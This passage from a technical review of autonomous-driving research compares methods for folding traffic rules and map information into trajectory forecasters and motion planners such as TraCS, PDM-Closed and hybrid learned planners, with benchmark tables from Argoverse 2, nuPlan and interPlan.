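Another neural network, a trust gate with about 50,000 parameters, determines whether to apply the rules. Its inputs include both sets of scores, the type of road user and the forecaster's internal representation of the scene.

For each recorded scene used to train the gate, the software searches for the value of $w$ that minimizes the average displacement error, weighted by the fused probabilities. The best value is usually close to 0 or 1, so on new scenes the gate switches the rules on or off.

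The forecaster, coder, judge and gate in TraCS are all trained models. The compiled logic program is the main part that is not learned.

Kohaut and colleagues say the gate learns to abstain where compliant behaviour is unlikely. It can do this for places or types of road user where behaviour often departs from the rules. Abstaining is harder when a driver is about to break a rule that nearly everyone obeys, because the gate would have to predict the violation, which is the original forecasting problem.

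The table shows how different gates change the Brier-minADE of three forecasters, DeMo, Polaris and QCNet, for a single candidate on Argoverse 2. This measure is the average error of the most probable candidate plus $(1-p)^2$, the same penalty as in the Brier-minFDE. Negative changes are improvements.

| Gate | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules always on | +0.0312 | +0.0842 | +0.0088 |
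| Trained gate, compliance scores shuffled between scenes | +0.0149 | +0.0252 | +0.0035 |
| Trained gate | −0.0039 | −0.0061 | −0.0047 |
| Perfect gate | −0.0808 | −0.1199 | −0.0425 |

Always applying the rules made all three forecasters worse. The trained gate achieved only 5 to 11 per cent of the improvement from the perfect gate, which makes its choices using the actual outcome. Shuffled scores also made the forecasts worse, which is good evidence that the small gains come from the content of the rules.

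The gate also needs fitting to each forecaster. A simplified gate trained for QCNet made Polaris worse by 0.029.

### Results on Argoverse 2

The overall gain is 0.3 per cent or less. The table gives the percentage change in the same measure by type of road user.

| Road user | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cars and similar vehicles | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
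| Buses | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Cyclists | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Motorcyclists | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Pedestrians | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.5 |

Some other scores got worse. Polaris's corresponding final-position score worsened by 0.7 per cent for buses and 0.3 per cent for cyclists. QCNet's score for the best of six candidates worsened by 0.2 per cent for both groups.

Part of the gain may come from higher confidence rather than more accurate positions. In the worked example, the leading candidate's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.51. If the new leader is just as accurate as the old one, the penalty $(1-p)^2$ falls from 0.36 to 0.24, a drop more than twenty times the average gain from TraCS. Consistent with this, the plain error measures for a single candidate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the original forecasters' figures. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that fusion sometimes picks a slightly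 less accurate path with more confidence.

The gains are concentrated in the scenes where the forecaster did worst. In the worst tenth of scenes, the score improved by 0.044 to 0.088, 9 to 19 times the average gain. The paper describes this as treating "tail risk". Some of the effect would probably appear with any reweighting, because in scenes selected for a bad first choice, switching to another candidate tends to help.

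The rule inference is also slow. It runs about once every 0.54 seconds, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers more than 5 metres in that time. The multiplication afterwards takes almost no time.

### Lower error and safer plans

Displacement measures give a metre of error the same weight whether it puts a pedestrian further along the pavement or in front of the car. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.90 to a person continuing along the pavement and 0.10 to the person stepping into the road away from a crossing, and these forecasts have mean compliance of 0.8 and 0.1 with the pedestrian rule. Fusion with $w=1$ lowers the probability of stepping into the road to 0.014. Since most people stay on the pavement, this improves the average score, and pedestrians are among the groups with the largest gains. But a planner that ignores improbable events would now be less likely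 to slow down for a person who does step out.

Kohaut and colleagues did not run a planner on their forecasts, which is necessary to measure safety. Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2020) ran one in *The Importance of Prior Knowledge in Precise Multimodal Prediction*, using an earlier method that includes traffic lights. The method represents the lanes as a graph and deletes the links that a vehicle may not use, such as a lane change over a solid line or a lane connection controlled by a red light. It then searches from the vehicle's current lane to find every lane the vehicle can legally reach.

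During training, the software samples trajectories from the forecaster. It rewards positions inside the reachable lanes and penalises positions outside them, but only at steps where the recorded driver was also inside. Steps where the driver ran the light, or went after it changed, have no effect on training, so the forecaster can still predict violations. In one example, it correctly forecast a vehicle turning into an unmapped driveway.

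Casas and colleagues fed the forecasts to the same planner and measured how often its planned path would hit another road user in the recording within five seconds. Without the rule penalties, the rate was 3.33 per cent. Adding the reachable-lane term lowered it to 3.00 per cent, and adding a second term that emphasised vehicles near the self-driving car's route lowered it to 2.75 per cent.

Safety improved, but the average error of the best of 50 samples got worse, from 1.39 to 1.60 metres on left turns and from 1.26 to 1.51 on right turns. The test is limited because the recorded traffic can't react to the plan, and because Casas and colleagues did not separate the effect of signals from that of lane markings.

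### Rules that a network can train on

Casas and colleagues used a training method that requires only a yes-or-no check of whether each sample obeys the rule. Other methods turn the rule into a smooth penalty, so that training can calculate which way to move each position. For the car's own path, *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) measures a violation $z$, which is positive when the path breaks the rule, and applies a smooth version of $[\max(0,z/\sigma)]^2$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. If $z$ is the distance past a stop line on red and $\sigma$ is 1 metre, the formula gives 0.25 for half a metre and 9 for 3 metres.

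A smooth penalty can push a forecast in the wrong direction. When Casas and colleagues replaced their yes-or-no rule with the distance to the nearest reachable lane, the forecasts followed lanes about as well, but the planner's collision rate rose from 3.00 to 3.25 per cent. In a turn, the nearest legal point may lie further back along the path, so the penalty makes the forecast vehicle slow down. Where lanes fork, the penalty may push the forecast onto the wrong branch.

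Some researchers build the rules into the network itself. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a differentiable logic layer for trajectory prediction that can check whether a forecast satisfies temporal-logic formulas. Such a layer reduces the need for labelled data. But engineers have to train it together with the forecaster, so unlike TraCS, it can't be added to a finished model from another supplier.

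*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) teaches a network traffic rules before training it on recorded driving. A language model writes a Python function for each rule, and a person checks it on test cases. The functions then label each of 415 fixed paths as legal or illegal in each scene. After learning these labels, the network trains on the recorded driving with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned.

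On nuScenes, training with all the rules cut the average error of the most probable path from 4.22 to 4.15 metres. Training with only the stopping rules cut it further, to 4.10, while training with only the road-boundary rule raised it slightly, to 4.25. In a simpler version of the network, the benefit of the rules grew from 0.22 metres with all the training data to 0.31 metres with a tenth of it.

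These results provide little evidence about red lights specifically, because Manas and colleagues group the red-light rule with the rules on giving way and pedestrian crossings and report no rate of red-light violations. Their network receives an image showing lanes, stop lines and recent movements, but they don't list signal colours among its contents. They point out that a network can't learn anything useful from a rule about something missing from its input.

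### Rules written in temporal logic

Formal traffic rules came from work on verification, where engineers need to determine exactly whether a trajectory is legal. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and tests them on recorded traffic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) does the same for German junctions, including those with signals.

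Temporal logic can express sequences that TraCS can't, because TraCS looks only at one position and the step to the next. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke give the rule that a driver must signal for $t$ seconds before overtaking:

$$G\big(\text{overtake}\Rightarrow P_{[0,t]}\,\text{turn signal}\big).$$

$P_{[0,t]}$ refers to the preceding $t$ seconds. The system also uses a language model to translate the law into formulas, and a person checks the results. Even a perfect formula needs inputs, and here the software would have to detect the turn signal.

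A formula that is only true or false can eliminate candidate trajectories but can't rank the ones that remain. Signal temporal logic adds a margin that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. For a rule that must hold at every step, the overall margin is the smallest margin at any step, so a single red-light crossing determines the score of the whole trajectory. TraCS uses a geometric mean instead, which greatly reduces the effect of a single crossing.

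*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) uses these margins in a rule-based forecaster for other road users. The forecaster ranks four rules: avoid collisions, follow the lane centre, align with the lane and keep to the speed limit. Breaking a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one improves the score, so the forecaster can predict that a driver will speed to avoid a crash. TraCS does not rank its rules and requires all of them to hold at once.

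Veer and colleagues run this forecaster beside a learned one and draw 20 candidates from the two. The share of each depends on how well it has predicted the same driver so far, so no trained gate is needed. If $\ell$ measures how much better the learned forecaster explains the latest position, its share $b$ becomes

$$b\leftarrow 0.98\,\frac{\alpha^{0.1}}{1+\alpha^{0.1}}+0.01,\qquad \alpha=\ell\,\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

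Because the exponent is only 0.1, the share changes very little. Even if the learned forecaster did four times better at every step ($\ell=4$), its share would settle at about 54 per cent. On a small version of the nuPlan dataset, the best of 20 candidates from the mix had an average error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.87 for the learned forecaster and 0.96 for the rule-based one. Since the mix stays close to half and half, most of this gain probably comes from pooling two different kinds of forecast. The system takes about 0.087 seconds per road user.

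A driver's past behavior is also a weak predictor of whether they will run a red light, because they may have driven normally until then. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the rules more weight when a scene looks unlike the training data. It ranks seven rules, with traffic lights third, after collisions and the drivable area. The paper tests this method on the self-driving car's own path, where following the rules more closely in an unfamiliar city is a sensible default. The extra weight on written rules could be misplaced in forecasts of other drivers, because people in an unfamiliar city may follow different customs.

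## Drivers who break rules and maps that are wrong

A filter that deletes every rule-breaking forecast can delete the path a vehicle is about to take if the driver breaks the rule or the map is wrong. Such paths are uncommon, but they include some of the most dangerous, such as an illegal turn across the self-driving car's lane.

### How often real driving breaks a map rule

*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* uses the KITScenes dataset, released in June 2026, to measure how often human drivers stay within mapped vehicle lanes. It checks 483 samples of human driving in German cities against a very detailed map. A sample is map-compliant at three seconds if all four corners of the car stay inside the mapped vehicle lanes at every recorded moment up to then. The permitted area excludes emergency lanes and most cycle lanes.

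The human drivers complied with the rule in 91.5 per cent of the 483 samples and broke it in the other 41, without hitting anything. Some violations were ordinary driving, such as moving onto an advisory cycle lane to pass a stopped lorry. Others came from the map, whose lanes do not always cover the full paved width. The paper gives both causes but not how many of the 41 belong to each. One of its two illustrated cases involves both, because a driver changes lane late where the road splits and crosses a gap between the diverging lanes that no mapped lane covers.

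More than half of the samples show junctions, lane changes, night drives or other demanding scenes, so the 8.5 per cent is not a rate for ordinary traffic. All of the samples record the car that collected the data, and other drivers may break rules more often.

If a filter had applied the same definition to forecasts of this car's path, it would have deleted the true path in 41 samples, however good the forecaster was. The harm depends on the kind of departure. If a corner of the car goes 0.3 metres over a cycle-lane marking, a nearly identical path 0.3 metres to the side passes the filter, so a planner would lose almost nothing. A filter that checks only the centre of the vehicle, as Vivekanandan and colleagues' does, would keep the original path as well. Deleting the late lane change is more serious, because the remaining candidates stay in one lane or the other. The forecast can then be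 wrong by a lane's width, and a self-driving car in the lane that the driver is entering gets no warning.

The filter is more likely to delete a true path when more vehicles are nearby. If each of ten vehicles had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of breaking the rule, the filter would delete at least one true path in $1-0.915^{10}$, or 59 per cent, of scenes. Most of the deleted paths would be harmless departures of the first kind.

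The filter would also correctly delete many paths. DiffusionDrive, the most compliant of the learned planners the KITScenes team tested, left the mapped lanes in about 78 of the same samples. In at least 37 of those, the human driver had stayed inside the lanes.

### Forecasts that start from the map

Demmler, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, measured a similar trade-off within a forecasting model. They started from the Motion Transformer, which builds each candidate trajectory from an intention point, a rough guess at where the road user will end up. The original network uses 64 fixed points for each type of road user, found by grouping the endpoints of recorded trajectories. These points don't depend on the road layout, so many fall in places the vehicle could not sensibly reach.

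Demmler and colleagues generated the points for vehicles from the map instead:

1. The software assigns the vehicle to a lane within 5 metres whose direction is within 45 degrees of the vehicle's heading. If there is none, it uses the fixed points, which happened for about 3 per cent of vehicles.
2. It follows lane connections and permitted lane changes to find every position that the vehicle could reach in eight seconds. It assumes a speed of up to 15 miles per hour over the limit, the largest excess in the dataset.
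3. It groups these positions into 64 points.

A mixed version pools the map-based points with the fixed ones, gives the map-based points three times the weight, and groups the combined set into 64 again. The table shows the results for vehicles on the Waymo validation data, using the best of six candidates.

| Intention points | Final error at 3 s | Final error at 8 s | Miss rate at 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
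| Fixed | 0.61 m | 2.63 m | 19.8% |
| From the map | 0.66 m | 2.57 m | 16.6% |
| Mixed | 0.61 m | 2.55 m | 19.3% |

The map helps at eight seconds and does not help at three, when the vehicle's present speed and direction largely determine where it goes.

The dataset has no labels for illegal driving, so Demmler and colleagues measured how far each vehicle's true endpoint lay from the nearest lawfully reachable position. For vehicles within 1 metre, both new versions beat the fixed points by about 20 centimetres. The map-only version lost its advantage between 1 and 1.5 metres and then fell steadily further behind the original. The mixed version stayed ahead up to 3 metres. Beyond that, the fixed points were best, although few vehicles were so far away. The map-only version did poorly on an illegal U-turn, a driver who cut across several lanes into oncoming traffic, and a car entering an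 unmapped car park. The mixed version could predict all three.

Distance from the mapped route is a crude measure of legality. Entering the car park was presumably lawful. The test also counts a car as lawful if it runs a red light and continues along its lane, because the search doesn't include signals and the car ends exactly on the mapped route. The experiment also understates the effect of a hard filter, because the network can move a candidate away from its intention point and a hard filter would not allow that.

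Demmler and colleagues argue that the main forecaster should focus on lawful movements, because false predictions of extreme manoeuvres could make the car react unsafely or uncomfortably. They proposed a separate module to identify and handle illegal manoeuvres, but did not build it.

### When the map is wrong

A map error affects every vehicle that passes, while an illegal turn usually involves one driver. For example, if roadworks send traffic onto the other side of the road and the stored map still has the old layout, a filter against wrong-way driving deletes the correct forecast for every vehicle in the diverted lane.

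The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists road closures and altered signs among the changes that a stored map can miss. Keeping maps current takes a lot of labour. The KITScenes maps cover 60 square kilometres and took more than 10,000 hours to annotate and review, or over 160 hours per square kilometre.

Even a perfect map gives wrong results if the car misjudges its own position or heading, and the survey notes that map-based forecasting is sensitive to such errors. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, the mapped lanes shift sideways by about 0.9 metres relative to a vehicle detected 50 metres ahead. For a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane, that is the whole gap between its side and the lane edge.

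Some errors come from annotation or sensor noise. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* describes a scene where noise puts a recorded car over the road edge, so the Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic favoured models that also left the road. The original model went off-road in 6.7 per cent of its simulations of that scene and scored 0.771 on the off-road measure, while two safer versions went off-road in 0.5 per cent and scored 0.176. The original's overall realism score was 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for the safer versions.

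A manual review found similar cases in about 6 per cent of the validation scenes. The paper attributes them to sensor noise and to incomplete maps, on which a car entering a parking area appears to cross the road boundary. These scores used the 2024 rules, and the organisers had indicated they would revise the scoring for 2025.

The errors did not make safer models score worse overall. When the researchers generated extra simulations and kept the safest, the off-road rate over their whole validation sample fell from 15.3 to 5.2 per cent, and the realism score rose from 0.724 to 0.758. The gain from removing the many bad paths outweighed the losses in the scenes with errors. A filter can therefore raise the average score even though it removes what the recorded driver did in some scenes.

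Wrong signal labels have the same effect as wrong lanes. In one Waymo scene that Yan and colleagues examined, several vehicles cross the stop line at speed while their signal is labeled red. A red-light filter would delete each vehicle's true path. A car on the road couldn't use Yan and colleagues' correction method unchanged, because it also uses what the vehicles do during the following second.

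### Maps built while driving

Some developers avoid out-of-date maps by having a network draw the lanes from live sensor data, but this introduces other errors. Wang and colleagues list occlusion, limited sensor range, lighting, weather and motion as sources of uncertainty in live maps.

*Uncertainty Matters* measures how much such errors affect forecasts. It tests the same type of forecaster on nuScenes with maps from three live mapping networks and with the dataset's own map. The miss rates in the table are the share of cases in which the best of six candidates ends more than two metres from the true endpoint.

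| Source of the map | Miss rate: forecaster treats the map as exact | Miss rate: each map point has its own stated error | Miss rate: errors stated for whole lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 9.8% | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| MapTRv2 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| MapTRv2-CL | 8.5% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| The dataset's own map | 5.4% | – | – |

With a live map treated as exact, the forecaster missed between 1.6 and 1.9 times as often as it did with the dataset's map.

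The last column uses a fuller description of the error. The mapping network outputs each lane edge as a line of points, with a best estimate and a covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = D + \kappa\,L L^{\top}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ describes errors that affect each coordinate separately. The term $LL^{\top}$ describes errors that points share, and $\kappa$ sets its weight during training. Shared errors matter because a badly calibrated camera tends to shift a whole line half a metre to one side, whereas a model that treats the points as independent allows for a jagged line. The forecaster receives these numbers with each map point, along with a score for the network's confidence that the line exists.

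Some of the improvement comes from better maps, not from telling the forecaster how uncertain the map is. Training the mapping networks in this way also made them more accurate. With MapTRv2-CL, average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 0.48 to 0.59. A better way of feeding the confidence score into the forecaster also helped, and with MapTR that change alone lowered the miss rate from 9.0 to 8.0 per cent.

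Other studies also report benefits from using map uncertainty in prediction. *Uncertainty Matters* builds on an earlier method that, according to Wang and colleagues, improved forecast accuracy by up to 15 per cent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) finds that errors in live maps usually occur where the mapping is uncertain, and passes on uncertainty about both the position and the type of map elements. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on how the vehicle is moving. Using the uncertainty selectively improved accuracy by up to 23.6 per cent.

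Live maps are much weaker on the elements that traffic rules depend on, such as signs. The KITScenes team trained four mapping networks to detect 46 kinds of map element, and the best averaged 9.3 out of 100 on precision and scored 2.3 on traffic signs. Live maps may therefore be good enough for checking lane edges long before they are good enough for checking signs.

### Keeping the futures that a filter would delete

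In 2020, Casas and colleagues made an early argument for soft constraints, on the grounds that hard constraints may not cope with rule-breaking drivers or map failures and can therefore produce unrealistic and dangerous forecasts. Their training penalty therefore does not apply where the recorded driver was outside the lawfully reachable lanes, whether because the driver broke the rules or because the map was wrong.

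The constraint is soft, so forecasts can still leave the reachable lanes. Casas and colleagues found that adding the rule terms reduced the share of sampled forecasts that end outside those lanes after five seconds from 48 to 39 per cent for left turns and from 40 to 28 per cent for right turns. Many of the remaining departures are mistakes, since most drivers stay in the reachable lanes.

Such mistakes can also be dangerous. In one of their scenes, the forecaster without the rule terms gave a significant probability to an oncoming vehicle entering the self-driving car's lane. The planner responded by steering into the opposite lane, and its planned path collided with the oncoming vehicle, which had stayed in its lane. Keeping every rule-breaking forecast therefore does not answer the objection.

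Even when a soft constraint leaves some probability on a rare illegal manoeuvre, the trajectories sampled for the planner may not include it. Casas and colleagues pass 50 sampled trajectories per vehicle to the planner. If an illegal turn has a probability of 1 per cent, it is missing from all 50 samples about 60 per cent of the time ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$).

Another reply is to reserve some probability for rule-breaking. Zhi, Ott and Ramos (2021), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction with Structural Constraints*, come near this from the opposite side. They take the learned distribution $p_0$ over future paths and look for the closest distribution that rarely enters an obstacle:

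$$\min_{p}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(p)\le 0.05.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution departs from the learned one, and $C$ is the probability of being inside an obstacle, averaged over time. On real traffic at a busy junction, 5.7 per cent of the learned forecasts broke the limit, and correcting them reduced their average error by 22 per cent. The limit allows some rule-breaking, which leaves room for map errors, but a forecast with none also satisfies it.

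Engineers would need to set a minimum probability for dangerous futures instead of a maximum, and the level is hard to choose. In the earlier junction example, the planner slows when the probability of a conflicting path exceeds 0.02, so reserving 0.01 for an illegal turn has no effect. Reserving 0.05 makes the car slow for every oncoming vehicle that could physically turn, although hardly any of them will. A useful minimum has to rise when a particular driver shows signs of turning, and predicting such a turn is the same problem that limits trust gates.

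Separate worst-case forecasts avoid the probability threshold. The planner receives the probable paths and a short list of dangerous movements that are physically possible, whatever their probability. It doesn't have to treat these movements as likely, only to make sure the car could still avoid a collision if one happened. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop. If the illegal turn would cross its lane 25 metres ahead, the car can keep its speed for now, because it could still stop if the other driver turned.

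This works less well close to the junction. With 5 metres left, the car could stop in time only if it were travelling below about 5.3 metres per second. A strict version of the rule would make the car crawl past every oncoming vehicle, so engineers still have to decide which worst cases to ignore, based on how probable they are. That decision is at least explicit, and it comes after the planner has had a chance to prepare. The separate module that Demmler and colleagues suggest could supply a list of these cases.

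Stating the map's uncertainty partly answers the objection that maps can be wrong. Suppose a forecast position lies 0.3 metres beyond the mapped road edge. If the edge's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, there is a 27 per cent chance that the position is on the road, and deleting the forecast would be rash. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. However, this accounts only for errors in the position of edges that the map contains. It gives no probability to a driveway missing from the map, and it does not help with forecasts of drivers who ignore a correctly mapped line.

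Separate worst-case forecasts come closest to solving the problem of drivers who break rules, because they keep a dangerous movement in the planner's input even when its probability is low. There is less evidence for them than for soft constraints, which reduced planned collisions in Casas and colleagues' tests. The two can be combined, with a softly constrained forecaster supplying the probable paths. For wrong maps, having the mapping network report its uncertainty has the best experimental support, but only for small errors in what the network has detected. Detecting closed lanes and missing roads takes evidence from outside the map, some of which can come from other traffic. If three vehicles in a row drive through a mapped kerb, the software should stop using that kerb to rule out the same path for the fourth.

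## Using rules to choose the car's own path

The car's own trajectory should almost never break a traffic rule, so many planners generate several trajectories, score each with a hand-written formula and follow the one with the best score. Hybrid planners add a trained network, which may supply some of the trajectories or take over when the rules produce no good one.

### PDM-Closed step by step

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that most later hybrids build on. A version of it won the 2023 planning competition on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. PDM-Closed contains no trained network. Ten times a second, it goes through six steps:

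1. It finds a route through the roadgraph and takes the centreline of the lanes along it.
2. It forecasts that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction for the next four seconds.
3. It generates 15 proposals. These combine five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) with three positions (on the centreline and one metre to either side).
4. It simulates a car trying to follow each proposal, because a real car can't track a line exactly.
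5. It scores the simulated paths.
6. It drives the path with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that path is about to cause a collision.

The speed along each proposal comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula published in 2000:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. Suppose the car is driving at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed, with a desired gap of 16 metres and $a$ = 1 metre per second squared. With a target speed of 15 metres per second, the car speeds up at 0.16 metres per second squared, and with a target of 12 it slows down at 0.12.

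The score multiplies three pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average:

$$\text{score}=C\cdot A\cdot D\cdot\frac{w_P P+w_T T+w_K K}{w_P+w_T+w_K}$$

$C$ falls to zero if the path causes a collision, $A$ if it leaves the drivable area, and $D$ if it runs against the direction of traffic. These three act as hard constraints, because progress cannot make up for a zero. The soft constraints are $P$, which measures progress, $T$, which measures whether the path keeps a safe time from any collision, and $K$, which measures comfort.

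Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead and the weights on $P$, $T$ and $K$ are 5, 5 and 2. The full-speed proposal hits the forecast pedestrian and scores 0. At 80 per cent of the limit, the car gets past with little time to spare, so $P=1$, $T=0$, $K=1$ and the score is 0.58. Both slower proposals keep a safe margin. Compared with the 80 per cent proposal, the car makes three quarters as much progress at 60 per cent, which scores 0.90, and a quarter as much at 20 per cent, which scores 0.69. The planner chooses the 60 per cent proposal because it has the highest score.

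This check can miss conflicts when it relies on a single constant-speed forecast. In the earlier junction example, an oncoming car that is about to turn illegally is still travelling straight ahead, so the planner finds no conflict until the turn begins.

### Where 15 proposals are not enough

Researchers usually test such planners in closed-loop simulation, where the planner drives a simulated car and its choices affect what the car meets next. On Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scores 92 out of 100 when IDM controls the other vehicles. IDM alone as the planner scores 77, as does the learned planner PlanTF. Diffusion Planner, a newer learned planner, scores 83.

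However, Val14 rewards careful lane-following. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include parked vehicles, accidents, roadworks, jaywalkers and required lane changes. PDM-Closed scores 42 on interPlan, with 0 at accident sites, 9 when it has to overtake and 18 at roadworks.

The proposals explain much of this. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in a lane 3.6 metres wide. Another car of the same width is parked half on the kerb, with its centre on the edge of the lane. If the moving car follows the centreline, it just touches the parked car. The proposal one metre to the left leaves a one-metre gap. PDM-Closed scores 74 on scenes like this, which need only a small shift. If the parked car fills the lane, all 15 proposals hit it or stop behind it, so no scoring formula could choose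 a path around it.

InterPlan's lane-change scenes show that a benchmark can overstate a planner's ability. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scores 62 on these scenes in light, medium and heavy traffic, and it beat every other planner on them in the original comparison. Lane changes are only one part of the InterPlan score, so a car that drives safely in the wrong lane probably gets most of the remaining points.

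In scenes with jaywalkers, PDM-Closed scores 48 and plain IDM scores 66. The interPlan paper points out that PDM-Closed compares its speed options over only two seconds. In one scene, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed, which passes a collision check but is poor driving.

### Handing control to a learned planner

Two recent designs use PDM-Closed for routine driving and a learned planner for the rest. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes the simpler one. Its learned policy trained by trial and error in simulation, with copies of the same network driving all the vehicles. It received a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road.

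The hybrid planner scores the 15 proposals as usual and drives the best one if its score is above zero. If all 15 score zero, because each would collide, leave the road or make no progress, the planner switches to the learned policy. It simulates the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each, with constant-speed forecasts of the other vehicles, and chooses the best using a hand-written, rule-based score.

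Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, use a more elaborate switch. A diffusion model generates additional proposals, and the PDM formula scores both sets. The software grades each planner's best score as excellent, ordinary or poor:

- If one planner is poor and the other isn't, the better one drives.
- If both are poor, the learned planner drives, to look for a way out.
- If neither is poor, the software uses a running weight that rises when a planner has been scoring well and falls when it hasn't.
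- If the rule-based planner has been excellent for several rounds in a row, it takes over again.
- If the learned planner has scored badly for several rounds, for example while stuck behind another vehicle, it keeps searching.

When the learned planner drives, SAH-Drive blends its best path with the best PDM path. The learned path has the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(s_{\text{PDM}}-s_{\text{learned}})}}.$$

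With $\alpha=10$ and scores of 0.9 for the learned path and 0.6 for the other, the learned path gets 95 per cent of the weight. Blending is riskier when the scores are close, because the midpoint between a path that swerves round a parked van and one that stays in the lane can run into the van.

The table compares each hybrid with its parts. Other vehicles follow IDM in all of these tests.

| Hybrid planner and test | PDM-Closed alone | Learned planner alone | Hybrid |
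|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig 2026, 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| Distelzweig 2026, 1,000 random Waymo scenes | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| Distelzweig 2026, Val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| Distelzweig 2026, interPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| SAH-Drive, Val14 | 92 | – | 90 |
| SAH-Drive, Test14-Hard (difficult nuPlan scenes) | 75 | – | 83 |
| SAH-Drive, interPlan | 40 | 62 | 64 |

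On the interactive scenes, the 2026 hybrid reached its goal far more often than PDM-Closed and caused fewer collisions. PDM-Closed reached its goal in 25 per cent of the scenes and caused a collision in 1.7 per cent. The learned policy reached its goal in 80 per cent and caused a collision in 4.0 per cent. The hybrid reached its goal in 77 per cent and caused a collision in 0.8 per cent.

On interPlan, the same hybrid design covered 44 per cent of the route on average, about the same as PDM-Closed, although the learned policy covered 70 per cent by itself. The switch may be the reason, because a car that waits safely behind an obstacle can keep a score just above zero, and then the learned policy never gets control. The team also dropped the one-second simulations in this test because nuPlan runs too slowly.

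Learned policies of this kind can overfit to the traffic they trained with. On the interactive scenes, the policy caused collisions 0.5 per cent of the time among copies of itself and 21 per cent among replays of recorded human drivers, compared with 11.5 per cent for the hybrid among the same replays. Part of the policy's increase occurs because the replayed drivers don't react to the car. These Waymo-based tests also leave out traffic lights and stop signs.

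Nearly all of SAH-Drive's gain on interPlan comes from its learned planner. Switching between planners adds two points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 80 scenes. The learned planner still relies on rules, because the PDM formula ranks its proposals. It is far better than PDM-Closed at overtaking, where SAH-Drive as a whole scores 78. The learned planner drove 6.7 per cent of the time in one routine scene and 43 per cent in one overtaking scene. Planning can take about a second when the diffusion model runs, compared with 0.1 seconds for PDM-Closed.

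### How much do better forecasts help?

If a planner with constant-speed forecasts can score 92, better forecasts may add little. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* by running five planners with their usual forecasts, with perfect forecasts of the ten nearest road users, and with none. For perfect forecasts, they used the recorded future when traffic replayed a recording, and the response IDM would produce when vehicles reacted to the car.

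Three of the planners are learned systems that connect forecasting closely to planning. DTPP builds a tree of options for the car and forecasts how other road users would respond to each. GameFormer predicts the motion of all road users, including the car, in repeated rounds. DIPP drafts a plan and then adjusts it mathematically to fit the forecasts. The fourth learned planner combines GameFormer with DIPP. The Val14 figures below use replayed traffic, and the interPlan figures use reacting traffic.

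| Planner | Val14: usual forecasts | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: usual forecasts | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | – | 30.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 33.9 | 30.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

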